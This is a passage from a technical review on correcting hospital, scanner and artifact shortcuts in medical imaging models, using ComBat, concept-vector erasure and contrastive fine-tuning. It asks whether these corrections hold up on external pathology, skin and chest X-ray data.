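Subtracting each hospital's mean is closely related to erasing a concept direction. With two hospitals, the difference between their means is the pattern-CAV for "hospital A", and subtracting the means gives the same result as the orthogonalization that Weber and colleagues applied to age, sex and race. Unlike a projection such as P-ClArC, subtracting the means only shifts each hospital's images as a group, so differences between patients at the same hospital are preserved. But it requires knowing which hospital each new image comes from.

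ComBat, a method from genetics, also corrects the spread. For each activation *j*, it estimates a shift $\gamma_{cj}$ and a scale $\delta_{cj}$ for each hospital, and computes

$$a'_j = \frac{a_j - m_j - \gamma_{cj}}{\delta_{cj}} + m_j$$

where $m_j$ is the value expected from everything except the hospital. Geneticists call such differences between laboratories batch effects, and their removal batch correction. Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues, in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*, brought the method to pathology embeddings.

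If the developer knows the diagnoses, $m_j$ can include them, which protects the disease signal while ComBat estimates the hospital's effect. A new patient's diagnosis is unknown, and without it both methods treat differences between the hospitals' patients as effects of the hospitals. If 80% of patches at hospital A and 20% at hospital B contain tumor, subtracting each hospital's mean makes hospital A's tumors look much less like tumors than hospital B's. If A had only tumors and B had none, the correction would erase the disease signal completely.

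De Jong and colleagues expect the directions that represent the hospital in pathology models to overlap with those that represent biology, because hospitals treat different groups of patients. They doubt that anyone can remove the hospital's influence afterwards without bias. He and colleagues proved a similar conflict for LEACE and chest tubes.

*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested ComBat with six foundation models, two ways of combining patches and four datasets, each with slides from two hospitals. They varied the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data from none to perfect, kept the test data free of any link, and averaged accuracy over the range. ComBat lowered this average in 34 of the 48 combinations and raised it in 14, with a mean change of −0.63 percentage points.

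ComBat's effect depended heavily on the dataset. It helped in 9 of 12 combinations on CAMELYON16, by as much as 7.8 points, but in only 5 of 36 on the other three datasets. On one set of breast cancer slides, one model did 8.5 points worse with ComBat. That set had only 39 slides of the rarer cancer type, so its estimates for each hospital were probably poor. The average also includes the case where hospital and diagnosis were perfectly linked, and no method could separate them using these data alone.

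The PathoROB team combined stain normalization with batch correction. According to BIFOLD, such corrections substantially reduced hospital-driven errors but did not remove them all. Ebbert and Della Corte report that even combining the two methods did not eliminate the drop in performance across medical centers.

Nonlinear corrections can remove more. Nguyen and Ho (2026), in *fmMAP*, use tissue labels to learn a new map of the embeddings that places patches of the same type close together. With all eight models they tested, this made the hospital harder to predict and raised average accuracy for tissue type above 96%. Because the tissue labels shape the map, it may discard information that other tasks need. Mengliang Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, adds a small network after the foundation model and trains it so that a second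 network can't identify the hospital. In tests on data from several centers, Zhang found that the hospital became much harder to predict, while disease classification stayed as accurate or improved. (The paper also introduces its own "Robustness Index", so scores with that name need checking before anyone compares them.)

Much of this evidence concerns methods related to concept erasure, and less of it tests CAVs or LEACE directly. Delzer and Bender's comparison included CAV corrections on tissue from two hospitals, with mixed results. Their test images came from the same two hospitals as the training images, so the results don't show whether the corrections would work at a third. The medical test of LEACE by He and colleagues used chest X-rays rather than pathology images.

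### Hospitals that were not in the fitting data

A correction fitted to known hospitals can remove only the differences among those hospitals. The means of *C* hospitals differ along at most *C* − 1 directions, so two hospitals give a single direction. If a new hospital shifts the embeddings by **u**, erasing the known directions removes the part of **u** that lies along them and leaves a remainder **r**. The head would not have learned to ignore **r**, because no training image varied in that way.

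The size of **r** probably depends on the equipment. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, mapped Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph node patches from five Dutch centers. Three centers used the same model of scanner, and their patches formed a single cloud. The other two used different scanners, and their patches formed separate clusters. A direction fitted to two of these clusters might therefore work for a new hospital that uses one of the same scanners, but there is little reason to expect it to work for a third type of scanner.

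An advantage of subtracting each hospital's mean is that a new hospital can estimate its own from unlabeled slides. But it must first collect enough slides, and the result is biased if disease is more or less common among its patients than elsewhere.

Some traces vary between slides from the same hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte examined nine prostate biopsies from nine patients at one hospital. Classifiers using embeddings from seven models identified which slide a patch came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Classifiers that graded the tissue were 20 to 27 percentage points less accurate on a new slide than on new patches from slides used in training. A hospital vector can't correct this, because all nine slides came from the same hospital. Some of the differences between the slides are biological, however, because each slide came from a different patient.

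### Fine-tuning on matched tissue

One way to handle unknown hospitals is to teach the foundation model how stains and scanners affect images in general. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), published in November, describes a method called SPECTRA. It uses a public dataset in which researchers stained sections of the same tissue with 13 versions of the usual stains and scanned each on seven scanners. The 91 images are aligned, so a tile at one location shows nearly the same tissue in all of them.

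Each training step picks two of these stain and scanner combinations and 900 locations. For a tile *i* from the first combination, the model has to find the matching tile among all 900 from the second. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of tiles *i* and *j*, the basic loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where τ is a constant, 0.07. The loss is small when the matching tile is by far the most similar. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so only the tissue can reveal the match. Training changes a small set of added weights, less than 5% of the model's size, and needs no diagnoses or hospital labels.

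Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, had reported similar results in July with ten models. As of September, their preprint did not disclose the training data or the loss, so other groups couldn't reproduce the procedure. The table gives the five models with results from both studies. The index is PathoROB's, averaged over three datasets. Patho-Bench is a set of slide-level tasks ranging from tumor subtype to survival, and CPTAC is a group of 38 classification tasks within it.

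| Model | Index, Filiot and colleagues | Index, SPECTRA | Patho-Bench score, Filiot and colleagues | CPTAC AUROC, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 54.1 → 55.8 | 0.649 → 0.687 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 0.759 → 0.908 | 54.6 → 58.0 | 0.664 → 0.690 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 0.757 → 0.907 | 55.6 → 57.3 | 0.675 → 0.698 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 → 0.917 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 54.4 → 56.8 | 0.673 → 0.690 |
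| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 55.4 → 56.8 | 0.679 → 0.688 |

The index rose for every model in both studies, and the gains were similar in the two studies. They also carried over to new sources. After fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of patches from the five Dutch centers grouped by tumor and normal tissue instead of by center, even though Filiot and colleagues had used no data from those centers in fine-tuning. SPECTRA's developers held back two scanners and three stains from training. On combinations that included at least one of these, the tuned models found the matching tile among 256 candidates at least 99% of the time across scanners and 88% to 93% of the time across stains.

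SPECTRA's gain in the index is somewhat overstated, because its developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. Fine-tuning also doesn't make every model robust. The original Phikon, which only Filiot and colleagues tuned, saw its index rise from 0.011 to only 0.244 on the lymph node data, so the hospital still dominated its embeddings.

Task performance improved much less than the index. Slide-level task scores rose by 1 to 4 points. On the PathoROB images, the accuracy of nearest-neighbor tissue classification changed by no more than 0.005 after SPECTRA, averaged over the three datasets. The SPECTRA paper cautions that none of its tests measures diagnostic accuracy. Four of its seven models gave less reliable probabilities after tuning, which matters if a hospital sets an alarm threshold on those probabilities.

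On a tissue classification task drawn from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, SPECTRA lowered the score in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. Each source code in that collection stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that recognizes the source can infer the answer. The lower scores could mean that the models lost this shortcut or that they lost real information about the tissue. In Kömen and colleagues' experiment, the hospital predicts the diagnosis in the training data, and the link is reversed in the test data. Repeating that experiment with the tuned models could help separate these explanations.

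## Do corrections for skin and chest images hold at other hospitals and on other scanners?

SPECTRA's developers tested their pathology models on scanners and stains kept out of training. Corrections for skin photographs and chest X-rays have rarely been tested this way. A correction can carry over to a new hospital in three senses. Detection carries over if the concept vector still separates images with the artifact from images without it. Suppression carries over if adding or removing the artifact still hardly changes the corrected model's diagnosis. The diagnostic benefit carries over if the corrected model finds disease better than the uncorrected one on the new hospital's images.

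A vector can keep detecting an artifact that it no longer suppresses. Suppose that a ruler at the new hospital moves the activations by **u**, and that **u** has a cosine similarity of *c* with the old ruler CAV. The movement along the CAV is *c* times the length of **u**, which is enough for detection if images otherwise vary little in that direction. Projecting out the CAV removes only that part and leaves a movement of

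$$\sqrt{1-c^2}\;\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert$$

With *c* = 0.6, the CAV might still detect rulers well, but the projection would leave 80% of the ruler's movement in the activations.

Successfully suppressing the chest-tube concept can also lower a model's score at a new hospital, because tubes still help an uncorrected model detect pneumothorax there. Most pretrained models seem to benefit from tubes. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compared several models trained on images and text, and all but one detected pneumothorax better on X-rays with tubes.

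### Most tests stay within one collection

Most concept-vector studies test corrections on held-out images from the same collection as the training images. Pahde et al. pasted their artifacts into both the training and test images of each dataset. Sharma's chest results all come from the NIH collection. He et al. used patients from one hospital, and even within that hospital, LEACE's guarantee held only partly for new patients.

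Askari and Golnari examined two X-ray collections but applied LEACE only to CheXpert. The pretraining data for RAD-DINO, one of the models they used, included CheXpert images, so they treat its results there as an upper bound. Even if a patient's images are left out when fitting a correction, they can already be in the model's pretraining data.

The main exception is *Efficient adversarial debiasing with concept activation vector*, which included outside X-rays and mammograms but used concept vectors only to choose which layers to retrain.

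### Does the vector keep its meaning?

In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues (2025) trained 16 network designs on each of three skin image collections, producing 48 models that distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles. They used a fourth collection, labelled for eight clinical signs such as irregular streaks, to fit CAVs for those signs. They then computed TCAV scores for every model on images from each of the first three collections.

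To compare the scores, they reversed those for signs that should count against a diagnosis, so that 1 always meant the expected effect, and then averaged the scores in groups. The median scores differed between collections by only 0.022 on average, and the largest difference for a single model was 0.238. They conclude that changing the collection has little effect on concept-based explanations.

The stable scores are weaker evidence for transfer than they seem. Each model's CAVs stayed the same, and only the images used to measure sensitivity changed. A weighted-sum head is equally sensitive on every image, so its TCAV score would be identical in all three collections even if the CAV were useless. These models were split soon after their last image-processing layer, so their heads were short and may have behaved much like a weighted sum. The three collections also had no labels for the signs,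 so Schwinghammer and colleagues could not check whether the CAVs still detected them. They contrast the stable scores with the models' diagnostic accuracy, which transfers poorly.

A more direct check is to fit a CAV for the same concept on images from two places and compare the directions. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo did this for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in the NIH and CheXpert collections (*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, 2025). They fitted each CAV on 250 X-rays with the condition and 250 without it.

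| CAVs compared | Cosine similarity, single CAVs | Cosine similarity, averaged CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| Both from NIH | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Both from CheXpert | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| One from each | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Maksudov and colleagues call the vectors stable across datasets because random directions would have a similarity near zero. But a similarity of 0.41 is low for a correction, since by the formula above, projecting out one collection's averaged CAV would leave 91% of the length of the other's. Sampling error explains little of the difference between collections, because averaged CAVs from the same collection agreed almost perfectly. The collections probably differ in patients, equipment and labeling.

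Atelectasis is a disease, and the direction for an artifact such as a tube or a ruler might be more consistent. The network was also an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce images rather than diagnose disease. The CAVs were classifier weights, and pattern-CAVs might agree better.

### Ink and rulers at another hospital

The two most informative external tests of corrections for skin images date from 2022. Neither used concept vectors, and their networks are now old, so they are mainly of historical interest. They still show what can happen when a correction is applied to images from elsewhere.

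Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, tested suppression on the 130 lesions that Winkler and colleagues had photographed with and without surgical ink. Winkler's device was proprietary, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei recreated its fault in their own network. They started with 35,574 public skin images, removed those of inked benign lesions, and made 20 augmented copies of each image of an inked malignant lesion.

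The comparison covered three corrections, all of which add a second head to identify the artifact. Learning Not to Learn trains the shared layers to make that head fail. Turning a Blind Eye trains them to make the head's predictions evenly spread over the possible answers. The third method combines the two.

Without correction, the AUROC fell from 0.990 on plain photographs to 0.902 on inked ones. Learning Not to Learn raised the AUROC on inked photographs to 0.957, closing about three fifths of the gap, and left it at 0.991 on plain ones. In a separate test with pasted rulers, the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.831, and the hybrid raised it to 0.958 without lowering it on plain photographs.

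This is good evidence that suppression can carry over, particularly for ink, because the ink was real and the lesions were the same. But there were only 23 melanomas, and the duplicated images had made the shortcut artificially strong. AUROC may also fail to reflect a rise in false alarms, as happened in Winkler's study, so a hospital would need to know the false alarm rate at its own threshold.

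### Removing the camera

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also tried to make their networks ignore the camera. They had no camera labels, so they used image size, which the archive's managers considered a good substitute. They sorted the training images into eight groups by size and applied the same three methods.

The table gives the AUROC before and after Turning a Blind Eye, the most successful of the three. Dermoscopic images come from a skin microscope, and clinical images are ordinary photographs.

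| Network | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical | Asan, clinical | MClass, dermoscopic | MClass, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.757 → 0.811 | 0.565 → 0.629 | 0.477 → 0.685 | 0.786 → 0.877 | 0.775 → 0.889 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.802 → 0.746 | 0.606 → 0.541 | 0.704 → 0.617 | 0.877 → 0.809 | 0.819 → 0.808 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.819 → 0.817 | 0.616 → 0.674 | 0.768 → 0.857 | 0.853 → 0.908 | 0.744 → 0.768 |
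| DenseNet | 0.775 → 0.809 | 0.559 → 0.622 | 0.655 → 0.743 | 0.851 → 0.863 | 0.695 → 0.788 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.762 → 0.751 | 0.528 → 0.593 | 0.671 → 0.735 | 0.784 → 0.818 | 0.605 → 0.746 |

The AUROC rose in 18 of the 25 comparisons, and the average change across all 25 was a gain of 0.04. However, ResNet-101 got worse on every test set, while the closely related ResNeXt-101 improved on four of the five. Learning Not to Learn, the best method for ink, improved only 10 of the 25 scores, so results on ink would have been a poor guide to choosing a method for the camera.

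Some of these differences are noise, because each MClass set has only 100 images, 20 of them melanomas, which makes a single AUROC uncertain by roughly 0.12 either way. The dermoscopic MClass images also come from the same archive as the training data, although the researchers removed the duplicates. Image size may reflect the patients as well as the camera, because clinics that use different cameras also see different patients.

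### Known artifacts and unknown ones

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, asked whether a model that ignores known artifacts reads lesions better in general. They first divided ISIC 2019 so that the correlations between seven artifacts and the diagnosis mostly reversed from training to testing. In the hardest version, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.35 in the training images and −0.34 in the test set.

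They sorted the training images into more than 90 groups by diagnosis and combination of artifacts, and trained with Group DRO. At test time they also replaced everything around the lesion with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the picture. On the reversed test set, the AUROC rose from 0.58 with ordinary training to 0.68 with Group DRO, and to 0.74 when the test images were also altered.

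They then tested the models on four outside sets:

| Test set | Images | Artifacts, compared with training | Effect of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH2, dermoscopic | 200 | Similar dark corners | Group DRO helped at every level of training bias, but adding noise hurt |
| PAD-UFES-20, clinical | 531 | Similar ink marks | Both steps together helped consistently |
| Derm7pt, clinical | 839 | Few dark corners, another style of ruler | Group DRO helped only when the training bias was high |
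| Derm7pt, dermoscopic | 872 | Few dark corners, another style of ruler | No gain, and ordinary training did better |

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the models learned to ignore the artifacts they were trained to ignore, but not to rely more on the lesion. This explanation fits, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. With four test sets, there is a one-in-six chance that the two with familiar artifacts would benefit most by luck alone. The sets also differ in their cameras and patients.

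Hiding the background with noise lowered scores on three of the outside datasets, although it had worked well within ISIC 2019. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the corrected models were still using weak, unlabeled cues in the surrounding skin.

In later slides, *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto (2024) showed the same four test sets and drew the same conclusion, that robustness to artifacts had not made the models robust in general.

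A method in which a person marks each new image might cope better with unfamiliar artifacts. In *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023), a person marks points on the lesion and on any artifacts, and the method sets to zero the 90% of channels that respond least to the lesion relative to the artifacts. The AUROC on a reversed test set rose from 0.584 to 0.750 with 20 points of each kind, and to 0.722 with one of each. The network needs no retraining, and a clinic could mark a kind of ruler that the developer had never seen. But this test, too, used only ISIC 2019.

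### Chest X-rays: fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

The largest external test of shortcut correction concerns age, sex and race. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They trained the networks for four diagnostic tasks, using ordinary training and five alternatives, including Group DRO and adversarial methods like those Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used.

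For each network, the team measured how much the rate of missed disease differed between patient groups. The corrections worked in Boston. A network with ordinary training missed an enlarged heart 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another, and several corrected networks closed that gap with a similar AUROC.

A small gap between patient groups in Boston did not reliably mean a small gap elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and patient attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lung and age, to −0.50, for pneumothorax and sex combined with race. It was negative in five combinations and below 0.5 in three more. Overall AUROC in Boston was a much better guide to AUROC elsewhere, so a hospital that checked only AUROC would miss the problem.

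One network trained on CheXpert wrongly called men and women healthy at almost the same rate when tested on CheXpert images. On images from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap between them.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways to choose a model using only data from the training hospital. Choosing the model whose activations contained the least information about the attribute gave smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Adversarial removal of the attribute did best among the training methods. This gives some support to removing an attribute before using a model at another hospital, even though a model's encoding of the attribute is a poor reason to remove it at the training hospital. LEACE or a CAV might not do as well, because adversarial training changes the whole network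 and can also remove nonlinear traces of the attribute.

Cooke and colleagues' correction, which uses edited X-rays, and the pneumothorax detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* also did well in external tests. Both target clinical shortcuts, again without concept vectors.

The pneumothorax detector's advantage was on patients without tubes, so the result depends on knowing who had one. The tube labels in the outside collections came from a separate tube detector trained on NIH images, and nobody checked them by hand. The coding agent had set the tube detector to miss as few tubes as possible, so the "no tube" group probably includes few patients with tubes, if the detector worked on the outside images too.

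Other tube detectors have been less accurate. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for one on CheXpert, measured on only 60 images, and discards the detector's uncertain predictions. So an external test of suppression can fail because of errors in its labels, even when the correction works.

### Why corrections fail to carry over

A correction can only remove the artifacts its developer built it to handle, and some corrections are closely tied to one image collection. *CAMEO* (2026) corrects for a ruler that often appears in the upper-right corner of images in HAM10000, a public skin collection, by setting the heat map to zero in the top 30% and rightmost 40% of the picture. This step would miss a ruler placed below the lesion, as another clinic might do. CAVs are more flexible, but one fitted to a single style of ruler may still match another style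 poorly.

The link between an artifact and a disease can change from one dataset to another. Ink made the device in Winkler's study more likely to predict melanoma, but pen marks seem to have had the opposite effect in the 2019 ISIC challenge. Bissoto's slides report that the models found about 70% of melanomas overall but 53% of those with pen marks. In the training images, pen marks appeared more often with other kinds of lesion. A correction that removes all dependence on ink would help in both cases, but one that overcorrects would not.

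In the earlier chest tube example, erasure lowered the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77 points, an amount that suited a hospital where most of these patients had a pneumothorax. If the model is used in a heart surgery ward where only 20% of patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, against 11% of the others, the average score is 0.20 − 0.77 = −0.57 with a tube and 0.11 without. The tube now counts strongly against pneumothorax, although pneumothorax is somewhat more common in patients who have a tube.

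**Activations shifted by another device.** The simplest case is a scanner that adds the same vector **s** to the activations of every image. P-ClArC then gives

$$\mathbf{a}' = (I - \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top)(\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{s}) + \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{z}^-$$

The projection cancels the part of the shift that lies along the CAV, and the rest reaches the head. If the head is a weighted sum, every score changes by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same but the alarm threshold no longer fits. In reactive P-ClArC, the shift also changes the output of the artifact detector, which may then trigger on every image or on none.

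Threshold failures of this kind occur in uncorrected X-ray models. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network that did best in its group on the NIH collection but had a sensitivity of 0.001 and a specificity of 0.999 on MIMIC-CXR, so it called almost everyone healthy. Across the study's models, AUROC fell much less than measures that depend on a threshold. The size of the fall depended more on the pair of collections than on the network's design.

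Real devices probably do more than add a constant. Pedersen and colleagues cite experiments that found image-wide noise in a network's early layers. A device's effect would then pass through many nonlinear layers before reaching the layer with the ruler CAV, and could stretch or rotate the activations there. If it did, the ruler's direction would change and the old CAV would no longer match it.

A hospital can find out which of these problems it has by testing in stages. Running the CAV on local images with and without the artifact shows whether it still detects the artifact. Pasting the artifact into local images tests whether the correction still suppresses it, and comparing average activations on local images with the developer's shows whether they have shifted. The hospital may then need only a new clean mean, threshold or CAV, which takes less work than correcting the model again from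 the start.

### Clinical use

The tests of ClArC, LEACE and related corrections described so far all used stored images. None followed a corrected model in daily clinical use, so they cannot show whether a correction changed what doctors did or what happened to patients. Manufacturers may have corrected products this way without publishing it.

Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI models and relied on the developer's assessment. They recommended that hospitals keep monitoring a model's performance after installing it, overall and for each patient group. For a corrected model, a hospital could also track missed disease and false alarms separately for patients with and without the artifact, and check them again whenever it replaces a scanner.
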